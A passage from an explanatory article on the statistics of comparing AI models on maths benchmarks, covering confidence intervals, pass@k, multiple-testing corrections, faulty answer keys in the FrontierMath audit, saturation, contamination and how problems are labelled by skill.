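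The paper simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions taken by models with known true scores. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The paper recommends two replacements. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, gives 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30 and 89% to 100% for a perfect 30. A Bayesian interval at first treats every true score as equally likely, then updates on the results. The main simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage because they draw the true scores from the same even spread it assumes. With other spreads, it still generally did at least as well as the usual interval.

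Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) defend small contests in *MathArena*, the original paper on the platform. They point out that such contests rank human participants, and they give each model four attempts per problem. They compare models with a paired permutation test, which swaps the two models' results at random and checks how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Across four final-answer contests with 130 problems in total, GPT-5 averaged 91.3%, with a 95% interval for rank from first to fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 77.3%, with an interval from twelfth to seventeenth. The contests clearly separate those two models, but they can't order the top three, which are within a point of one another.

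A further check used 100 answers per problem from each of four models to calculate 25 scores per model, each based on four answers per problem. Each model's scores clustered tightly, which supports using four answers. But every score came from the same problems, so the check doesn't show how much scores would vary with a different set.

The published intervals for the scores count every answer as a separate observation. On 20 Project Euler problems, GPT-5 scored 55% over 80 answers, with an interval of ±10.9 points. If GPT-5 always solved some problems and never solved the rest, repeated attempts would add no information, and the interval for new problems would be ±21.8 points. Miller warns against pooling answers like this. For a claim about those 20 problems alone, though, the published interval is conservative because it includes some of the variation between problems.

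Comparing small contests with one another gives better evidence that their results generalize. Model rankings on the AIME and two university-run contests correlated above 0.8. When models' scores range widely, rankings can correlate that highly even if models with similar scores swap places. Repeated runs of a 30-problem contest can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones and establish small gaps on those particular problems, but they can't show that a small gap would recur on the next contest.

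### Which claimed gains survived a retest?

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published training methods under a common setup, with ten runs per model on each AIME. Several of these methods used reinforcement learning on the same small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
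|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% (4.8) | 22.3% (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% (6.0) | 21.3% (4.2) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% (5.5) | 24.0% (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% (4.3) | 27.0% (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% (6.6) | 30.3% (4.3) |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the retest Open-RS1 was no better than the original model on either AIME exam. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both exams and was the only variant of the original model that Hochlehnert and colleagues judged to have improved robustly across the benchmarks.

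Some of their other conclusions are too harsh. They report no significant improvement for STILL-3 and argue that recent gains fall within the original model's range of scores. But that range is for single runs, and the comparison is between ten-run averages, which vary much less. STILL-3's 6-point gain on the 2024 exam is about 2.6 times its standard error of 2.3 points, so it probably did improve on those 30 problems. Its 1.7-point gain on the 2025 exam could easily be due to chance.

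They also conclude that FastCuRL's training overfitted it to familiar problems, because its gain fell from 7.6 points on the 2024 exam to 4.7 on the 2025 exam. But that 2.9-point drop is only about one standard error, even before allowing for the choice of problems.

### Can one model lead on pass@1 and another on pass@k?

The same retest shows that a gap can depend on whether the evaluator reports pass@1 or pass@k. If a model solves a problem on *c* of *m* attempts, the standard estimate of its pass@k on that problem is

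1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *m* are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

The table shows the gains of three trained models over their starting points on the 2024 AIME, in percentage points.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 |
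|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 | −3.5 | −3.6 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7 | +10.9 | +13.5 |

DeepScaleR's gain almost disappears when each model gets ten attempts. Its training seems to have made it more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve occasionally. S1.1-7B's gain grows, which suggests it can solve problems its starting model almost never could. II-Thought is ahead on one measure and behind on the others, but with only 30 problems, these differences are small enough to be chance.

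Pass@k also needs more runs, because *k* attempts yield only one observation of success or failure per problem. *AutoformBench*, whose long Lean tasks are expensive to repeat, gives each model three runs on a panel of 72 problems. It reports pass@3, each run's score, and the number of problems with the same outcome in all three runs. Its researchers fixed the panel before seeing any repeat runs, so they could not choose problems that made the models look stable.

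### Do rankings settle when the problems vary?

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura et al., 2026) tested whether model rankings hold when the problems are rewritten. It turned 248 school-level word problems into templates in nine languages, so that the names and numbers could be changed and an irrelevant sentence added. It then ranked 18 models by their scores on the original problems and by their average scores over three, five and ten new versions.

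| Model | Original | Three versions | Five versions | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3rd | 6th | 7th | 7th |
| GPT-5 | 6th | 5th | 4th | 4th |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7th | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10th | 7th | 6th | 5th |

Chance doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall from its original rank. Its score dropped from 85.4% to about 70%, far more than its margin of error, and changing only the numbers in the problems lowered it by nearly 13 points. Chance better explains the smaller changes in rank between three, five and ten versions. Four of the top ten models changed places between three and five versions, but only DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 120B, which were almost tied, changed places between five and ten. Xu and colleagues recommend five versions as the default.

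GPT-5's margin of error was ±4.1 points with three versions, ±2.0 with five and ±1.1 with ten. These margins match a calculation based on how much the score varies between versions. They account for the choice of names and numbers but not the choice of the 248 underlying problems. The rankings may also differ for models that reason at length, because the researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible.

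Versions of the same problem are not independent, so an analysis that treats them as independent will understate the standard error. MGSM, the benchmark that MGSM-Pro extends, asks the same 250 questions in several languages. For one model, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when counting every translation as a separate question and 1.62 when grouping the translations of each question. Xu and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare reasoning in English with reasoning in the problem's own language, but they count five versions of each problem as separate pairs, so their *p*-values are probably too small.

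### What happens when a test is split into skills?

Each score in a skill profile is based on only part of the test. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. A category with five problems and one attempt at each can't produce a significant difference between two models, because even if one model solves all five and the other solves none, *p* = 0.0625.

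Heron 2, the hypothetical model from the first section, solved 11 of 15 modular-arithmetic problems, and Heron 1 solved 6. Even if Heron 2 solved every problem that Heron 1 did, the models again differ on only five problems, which is too few for significance. Showing that the gap lies in modular arithmetic is harder still, because the gain there has to exceed the gain elsewhere. Heron 2 gained 33 points in modular arithmetic and 2 points on the other problems, a difference of 31 points with an unpaired standard error of about 20.

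Testing many skills also creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If two models are equally good at twelve skills, the number in GAUSS, and an evaluator tests each skill at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

assuming that the tests are independent. A reader who sees only the most striking skill cannot tell how many others the evaluator tested.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twelve skills, each *p*-value has to be below about 0.004. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of reporting any false difference at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false differences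 among those reported, which suits an evaluator looking for skills to investigate further.

Corrections can change which gaps on a leaderboard are significant. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

Corrections also increase the number of problems a test needs. Suppose that one model is 20 points better at a skill and the models differ on 30% of its problems. With one attempt per problem, a paired test needs about 56 problems for 80% power. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve skills, it needs about 100 per skill, or 1,200 in all if each problem has a single label.

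Partial pooling is an alternative that adjusts the estimates themselves. It moves each skill's gap towards the overall gap, and it moves the noisiest gaps furthest. In its simplest form,

adjusted gap = overall gap + *w* × (skill gap − overall gap), with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the skill's gap and *τ* is how much the true gaps vary between skills. Heron 2's overall lead is 10 points, and its 33-point lead in modular arithmetic has a standard error of 17. If true gaps typically vary by 10 points between skills, *w* is about 0.26 and the adjusted lead is 16 points. With 150 modular-arithmetic problems instead of 15 and the same scores, *w* would be about 0.78 and the adjusted lead about 28 points.

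Bowyer and colleagues use a related statistical model for tests made up of groups of questions. They assume that an AI model's accuracy in each group varies around its overall accuracy, and they estimate the amount of variation from the results. In their simulations, only this method gave intervals that contained the true overall score as often as they should at every test size.

Partial pooling depends on a good estimate of *τ*, which is hard to get from twelve noisy gaps. It can also hide a real strength. If Heron 2 had improved only at modular arithmetic, partial pooling would still pull its gap on those problems towards the overall lead, and only more problems with that label could correct the error.

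## Can faults in the test create or hide a difference?

More problems and more attempts reduce the error due to chance, but they don't correct faults in the test. Wrong answer keys, saturation and contamination can distort the gap between two models, however many times the test is rerun.

### How does a wrong answer key change a gap?

A problem is faulty if its stored answer is wrong, its wording is ambiguous, or the checking program rejects correct answers. Let *f* be the share of faulty problems on a test. Two models solve shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the sound problems, and they earn the point on shares *g*₁ and *g*₂ of the faulty ones. The measured gap is

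(1 − *f*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + *f*(*g*₁ − *g*₂).

If neither model scores any points on the faulty problems, the second term is zero and the faults only shrink the gap. Suppose 40% of the problems are faulty and the models solve 90% and 60% of the rest. They score 54% and 36% on the whole test, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30.

The second term can favour either model. A model can earn the point on a faulty problem by making the same mistake as the problem's author or by guessing what the author meant, while a more careful model loses it.

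In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems from Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. One fault was in the grading program, so staff regraded old answers and found that GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was in the problem statement. Staff corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. Those two configurations each gained about 4 percentage points on the 48-problem tier. All the models that gained were OpenAI's, so the faults had hidden part of OpenAI's lead.

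Faults concentrated in one subject distort a skill profile. Suppose the two models above solve 90% and 60% of sound problems in both algebra and geometry, but 40% of the geometry problems are faulty. The profile would show scores of 90% and 60% in algebra but 54% and 36% in geometry. A reader would wrongly conclude that both models are worse at geometry and that the stronger model's advantage is smaller there.

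### What did the 2026 audit of FrontierMath find?

Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors than the audit found. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before it entered the benchmark, and Epoch AI ordered second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, gives an estimated error rate of 7% at the original release. By October 2025, staff knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but Epoch AI assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

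OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI started an independent audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for possible faults and mathematicians checked the results. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. The figure was higher after the human review. Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June.

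| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The earlier reviews probably missed so many errors because a full check means solving the problem again, which can take a specialist days. A model can attempt every problem repeatedly at little expense, but screening by models may be biased. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 tended to flag problems where their own answers disagreed with the key, the audit would have been more likely to find errors that lowered those models' scores than errors that raised them. The human check could prevent wrong corrections, but it could not find errors that neither model had flagged.

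The audit also changes the meaning of the old scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists these results for Tiers 1–3, from before the corrections:

| Model | Version 1 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% |

Only 172 of the 300 problems, or 57%, needed no correction, so a model that solved all of them and got no credit for the others would have scored about 57%. The strongest models may already have been close to the highest score that the faulty test allowed, even though GPT-5.5 Pro seemed to fail nearly half of the problems. According to Epoch AI, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025. The remaining 43% happens to match the share that the audit later found faulty. The two groups may not contain exactly the same problems, but many that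 looked too hard were probably faulty.

### Why did the rankings stay similar?

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that version 2 raised all scores but left the rankings similar. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 took first place, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its lead over the old records comes partly from the corrections and partly from a better model.

The cleanest comparison between the two versions is for GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4. It solved six of 48 problems (13%) in Epoch AI's first run with the usual harness, and the regrading in January 2026 added one more. On version 2, it solved eight of 41 (19.5%). That result comes from a new run, so the extra problem may be due to chance. Either way, correcting the test added only a few percentage points, because GPT-5 Pro also failed most of the sound problems.

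A stronger model has more to gain from correcting the test. If faulty problems earn no points, each version 1 score is the model's score on sound problems multiplied by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the share of faulty problems. Dividing by 1 − *f* recovers the score on sound problems, which keeps the ranking the same but widens every gap. For Tiers 1–3, dividing by 0.57 would raise GPT-5.5 from 51.7% to about 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.9% to about 64%, widening the gap from 15 points to 26. The 90% estimate is too high, because Fable 5 led version 2 with only 87%. Models must have earned some points on faulty problems, or the corrected problems must be harder than the rest. Still, the calculation shows how scores and gaps can change a lot while the ranking hardly changes.

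Models that were nearly tied could still change places. GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 0.7 points in version 1, or two of the 290 private problems, while the audit changed more than 120. The version 1 ranking is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but almost no evidence of whether GPT-5.5 Pro was better than GPT-5.5.

Comparing scores from different versions of a test is much riskier. One public leaderboard lists Epoch AI's version 2 scores for Tier 4 alongside a GPT-5.5 Pro score of 39.6% from April 2026, before the corrections. This puts the model in eleventh place, behind Qwen3.8-max at 46.3%. Only 62% of the original Tier 4 problems were sound, so the same rough correction would raise GPT-5.5 Pro to about 64%, well ahead of Qwen.

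OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of more than 25% for o3, but Epoch AI later measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that OpenAI had tested a prerelease model and that the benchmark had changed in the meantime.

### What happens as scores approach 100%?

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026, as 量子位 reports, models had solved every problem in the corrected tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared it saturated. OpenAI used the same word when it announced GPT-6 Astra. The best results that Epoch AI had recorded for leading models by mid-October were:

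| Model and effort | Tier 4 score | Problems failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 97.6% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 95.0% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol (max) | 90.0% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 87.8% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 80.5% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 78.0% | 9 |

GPT-6.1 Sol got a perfect score, but a lead must be at least six problems to be significant. It is therefore significantly ahead of Sonnet 5.5 and Argon, but not of the four models that scored between it and those two. No future model can score higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on this test, however much better it is at mathematics.

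Gaps between models' success rates shrink near 100% because a stronger model has few failures left to eliminate. The odds of solving a problem are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a new version of a model multiplies these odds by 2.7 on every problem. On problems that the old version solved 50% of the time, the success rate rises by 23 points, to 73%. On problems that it solved 95% of the time, the rate rises by only about 3 points, to 98%.

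In a skill profile, this can look like a gain in whichever skill has the hardest problems, as it could for Heron 2. Equal gaps in percentage points can also mislead, because a rise from 50% to 53% is a small improvement in odds, while a rise from 95% to 98% means the model fails fewer than half as many problems.

Saturation can also hide a difference in method. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. According to 量子位, Pantone said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to the intended one. Two models with perfect scores could differ in the same way.

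When models score near the maximum, faulty problems also make up a larger share of their failures. If 3% of a test's listed answers are wrong, a model that scores 97% may have made no mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each failed 45 of 1,319 problems. They removed ambiguous problems and corrected wrong answers to create GSM8K-Platinum. On this version, Claude failed two problems and Llama failed 17. Faults in the original test had caused most of the failures and hidden a large difference in how often the models made real mistakes.

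The few failures on Tier 4 are probably the models' own errors, because at least one model has matched the answer key on each problem. A model working independently is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer as the key, although it could if the problem's author made a common mistake.

Replacing a saturated test with a much harder one can leave too few solved problems to compare models. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra's lead of two problems gives a *p*-value of 0.5, so the test can't yet rank the models reliably. It can still show that a model has done something no person had done before, which may be more interesting than a ranking.

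### Why does contamination tend to favour the newer model?

A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text. If a contest took place after the older model's training data was collected but before the newer model's was, only the newer model's data can contain the problems. That data may include the answers or full solutions. It may also include a close copy of a problem, or a discussion that mentions only the key idea, which is harder to detect.

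How much contamination raises a model's score depends on the model's ability. Suppose a model has seen a share *c* of the problems, solves those with probability *m*, and would otherwise have solved them with probability *s*. Contamination then adds *c*(*m* − *s*) to its score. If *c* is 20% and *m* is 95%, a model that would otherwise solve 60% of the problems gains 7 points, and one that would otherwise solve 20% gains 15. Two versions of a model that would both otherwise solve 60% could therefore score 7 points apart if only one had seen some of the problems.

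Contamination is also unlikely to affect every subject equally. Famous contest problems, for example, attract far more online discussion than exercises written for a single course. If the newer model's training data had included half of a test's number-theory problems and none of the others, the same calculation would give it an extra 17 or 18 points in number theory alone, which would look exactly like a new skill.

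Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The two exams may differ in difficulty, so the researchers used human contestants' results to estimate what each model should have scored in 2024, given its score in 2025. Most models beat that estimate by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B beat it by nearly 60. Two models with the same score on the 2024 exam could therefore have very different abilities. The adjustment assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models alike. That may not be quite right, but any error is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

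In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested directly for memorised problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, but never did so on a set of problems published after its release. A model can't deduce the exact wording of the rest of a problem, so it must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. The test can miss contamination, however, because a model may remember a solution without being able to recite the question.

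New problems help, but they can closely resemble older ones. Some problems on the 2025 AIME had near copies online before the contest.

An evaluator who knows both models' training dates can estimate the effect of contamination by sorting problems by publication date. Suppose the newer model leads by 12 points on problems published between the two dates and by 5 points on problems published after both. If the two sets are equally difficult and similar in subject, about 7 points of the first lead come from contamination. Published training dates are often approximate, though, and later stages of training may use newer material.

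### Do altered problems reveal memorised answers?

Another approach is to write new problems that closely resemble the old ones, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their test, GSM1k, imitates GSM8K in style and matches it on measures such as human solve rates and the number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. The correlation was only moderate, so memorisation probably wasn't the whole explanation.

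*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, mainly when the numbers changed. Adding a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. This larger drop is weaker evidence of contamination, because a distracting sentence can mislead a model that has never seen the original problem.

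*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to harder problems, changing the variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam contest. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the altered ones. Altering problems can also reverse which of two models scores higher, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in Xu and colleagues' *MGSM-Pro*.

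The main objection is that altered problems may be harder. Larger numbers make arithmetic more difficult, and a contest problem's original constants may have been chosen to allow an elegant solution. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) alters 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, once so that the original method still works and once so that it fails. On the second set, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of the models' mistakes came from applying the familiar method where it no longer worked. But a problem that needs a new method may also be harder for a solver who has never seen the old one, so the drop may reflect added difficulty as well as memorisation.

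Extra difficulty in the altered problems can distort a comparison of two models, even when both face the same problems, because it lowers their scores by different amounts. If the changes divide every model's odds of success by 2.7, a model that scored 95% falls to about 88%, while one that scored 60% falls to 36%. The weaker model's drop is more than three times as large, even though neither model has memorised anything. An evaluator can check for this by giving the original and altered problems to people, or to models trained before the originals were published. If those solvers find both sets equally difficult, a large drop in another model is much better evidence of contamination.

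### Did OpenAI's access to FrontierMath help its models?

FrontierMath's problems are private, which prevents most accidental contamination. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see much of it. Epoch AI acknowledged in a statement that it had not communicated clearly enough about this arrangement. Its contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to the statement, Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's permission to give other companies the problems OpenAI commissioned.

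Before the audit, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI. In Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in early 2025 that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Even without training on the problems, a company could use them to decide which of several experimental models to release or which subjects its training should cover.

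If the solutions helped OpenAI's models, those models should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro's results point in both directions:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference significant. The 10-point difference on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is compatible with either a substantial benefit or none. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did much better on the withheld problems, as GPT-5.2 Pro had in an earlier test by Epoch AI. These results make it unlikely that OpenAI's models had simply memorised the Tier 4 solutions.

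These results don't rule out a smaller benefit, because the withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier. If other companies' models also scored 30 points higher on the withheld problems than on the ones OpenAI has, there would be no sign that access had helped OpenAI's models. If other companies' models scored 45 points higher, OpenAI's smaller difference would suggest that access had helped. Comparing OpenAI's models with their rivals on both sets would therefore be a better test than looking at OpenAI's models alone. On Tiers 1–3, even that comparison would miss any advantage from seeing the problem statements, because OpenAI has all of them.

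## How are problems sorted by skill?

A skill profile depends on which problems evaluators count as tests of each skill, a choice they cannot check against an answer key. They record this choice in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each problem and a column for each skill. They enter a 1 where they judge that a problem needs a skill and a 0 elsewhere. In the simplest kind of profile, a model's score for a skill is the share of problems marked 1 for that skill that it solves. Two evaluators can therefore produce different profiles from the same answers.

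### One problem, four labels

One problem in the MATH benchmark asks for *x* + *y*, given that *x* + sin *y* = 2008 and *x* + 2008 cos *y* = 2007, with *y* between 0 and π/2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives sin *y* = 1 + 2008 cos *y*. A solver may notice that sin *y* is at most 1 and cos *y* is never negative in this range, so cos *y* must be 0, which gives *y* = π/2 and *x* = 2007 at once. A solver who misses this can square both sides, replace sin² *y* with 1 − cos² *y*, and solve a quadratic equation in cos *y*.

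| Way of labelling | Label |
|---|---|
| School subject | Precalculus |
| Expert judgement | Using the bounds of sine and cosine |
| Language model | Solving systems of trigonometric equations |
| Clustering a model's internal activity | Turning constraints into equations and eliminating variables |

The first label comes from MATH. The middle two are examples of what an expert and a language model might write. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last label, and it grouped solutions by what happened inside the model that wrote them.

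The "precalculus" label groups this problem with problems about vectors and matrices. The internal clustering groups it with a geometry problem about a trapezoid and a number-theory problem about digits, because the model solved all three by setting up equations and eliminating variables. A model that failed this problem would get a lower score for precalculus in one profile and for algebraic elimination in another.

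### What do experts assume when they label a problem?

Subject labels usually come with the dataset, so they cost nothing, but a single subject can contain many different methods. Expert labels can be much finer. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, use fraction exercises for which educational researchers have long had an expert Q-matrix. Under its conventions, three exercises look like this:

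| Exercise | Subtract fractions | Simplify | Separate whole numbers | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 9/12 − 2 3/12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 4/11 − 2 7/11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first exercise needs borrowing if the pupil subtracts the whole numbers and the fractions separately. Because 4/12 is smaller than 7/12, the pupil has to rewrite 4 4/12 as 3 16/12. A pupil who converts both numbers to improper fractions gets 52/12 − 31/12 = 21/12, or 1 3/4, without borrowing, so the 1 under "borrow" is wrong for that pupil.

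Expert labelling is also slow, so some evaluators use a language model for part of the work. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), a model links problems to abilities using school and university curricula and Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals. Experts check a sample of the links and review the whole list of abilities. The model then fills in the Q-matrix under their supervision.

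### How does a language model label thousands of problems?

Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, asked GPT-4 to name the skill needed for each of 7,500 MATH problems. It produced about 5,000 different names, most too specific to reuse. One problem asks for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area equals its perimeter. GPT-4 labelled it "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation". The researchers then had GPT-4 merge similar names into 117 broader skills and relabel every problem. The triangle problem's new label was "understanding of triangles".

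The broader labels helped in choosing worked examples. GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the MATH test when each problem came after worked examples with the same skill label, compared with 50.3% when the examples came from the same subject. But even after merging, the final list for GSM8K includes both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication", which splits the results for one skill between two columns.

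Each problem also got only one label, although many need several skills. On one problem, GPT-4 chose the right counting method but miscalculated the number of diagonals in a hexagon. A profile based on single labels would record that mistake as a weakness in counting.

Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, extended the method to several skills per problem. They labelled 9,523 problems from five benchmarks, of which only MATH is devoted to mathematics, in four steps:

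1. GPT-4o mini reads each question, without its solution, and names two to four skills. Each name must combine a mental process with a subject, as in "computing modular arithmetic in residue classes". The prompt forbids general names such as "problem solving". This step produced 13,276 different phrases.
2. A second program converts each phrase into 768 numbers, chosen so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
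3. A clustering program starts with every phrase in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that are closest on average, until 100 remain. Each group becomes a skill.
4. The Q-matrix gets a 1 wherever at least one of a problem's phrases belongs to that skill's group.

GPT-4o mini named an average of 2.9 skills per problem, but the finished table has only about 1.5 per problem because several phrases for the same problem often ended up in one group. The groups vary widely in size. The largest that Arda and colleagues describe, about whether nested statements are true, has 1,880 problems, while 36 of the 100 groups have fewer than ten, too few for most comparisons.

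Arda and colleagues tried seven different numbers of skills between 50 and 500, and predicted models' answers about equally well with each. They chose 100 partly to keep the list readable. GAUSS uses twelve skills.

A group's name can also be misleading. The "Quadratic Formula" group has 451 problems, and at least two of them don't need the quadratic formula. One asks for the domain of √(√(*x*² − 16) − 3), which requires *x*² − 16 ≥ 9, so *x* ≥ 5 or *x* ≤ −5. The other asks for the greatest value of an expression whose variables lie in given ranges. A low score in this column could therefore reflect trouble with inequalities.

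### Are the labels right?

Arda and colleagues asked three annotators with master's degrees in engineering to check 780 of the table's assignments, covering all 100 skills. The annotators saw each question with a more descriptive version of the skill's name and judged whether answering the question required that skill. A majority of them accepted 652 assignments, or 83.6%. They agreed with one another fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.715, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

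This check covered only the 1s in the table. It tested whether problems needed the skills that GPT-4o mini had named, not whether they also needed skills it had missed. Missing skills can distort a profile just as much. Suppose one model leads another by 30 points on problems that need a certain skill, and the two are equal on all others. If a share *a* of the labelled problems and a share *b* of the unlabelled ones need the skill, the lead on labelled problems exceeds the lead on the rest by

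30 × (*a* − *b*) points.

If *a* is 84%, which is close to the annotators' figure, and no labels are missing, the difference is 25 points. If 20% of the unlabelled problems also need the skill, the difference falls to 19 points. An evaluator would then need roughly 2.4 times as many problems to detect it as with perfect labels.

Zhang and colleagues found that missing skills were by far the most common disagreement between model-made and expert skill tables (Q-matrices). They had four language models solve 11 fraction exercises and label each step of their working, and built the tables from the labels. Across the four tables they examined most closely, 32 of the 176 entries differed from the expert's. In 29 of them, the model had left out a skill the expert had included, so a check like SkillEval's could have caught only the other three.

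But some of those omissions were reasonable. A model sometimes carried out an operation within a step it had labelled as something else. The expert table may also be wrong in places. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with 536 people's answers, two statistical methods flagged the same three of its 1s as doubtful, and the models usually left out two of those.

The labels also changed between runs, with an average of 41% of entries changing at least once over 100 repeats. When the models filled in the table directly, without solving the exercises, only 25% changed, and the tables agreed with the expert's on 88% of entries instead of 81%. Even labels that never changed could be wrong. At two of its three settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same table in all 100 repeats, and it differed from the expert's on four of the 44 entries.

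Labels also depend on whether the labeller sees a solution. Arda and colleagues relabelled 2,470 problems from MATH and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, once from the question alone and once with a reference solution. They measured overlap as the number of words the two sets of labels shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. The overlap was 0.37, compared with 0.73 between two runs that used only the question. Some of the drop may come from the labeller borrowing the solution's vocabulary, but the solution probably also led the labeller to name different skills, because it uses a particular method where the question may allow several.

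It isn't clear which labels are better. Another language model compared the two sets on 600 problems and gave a consistent preference on 357 of them. It preferred the labels made with the solution in 49.6% of those cases.

### Do models organise mathematics by subject?

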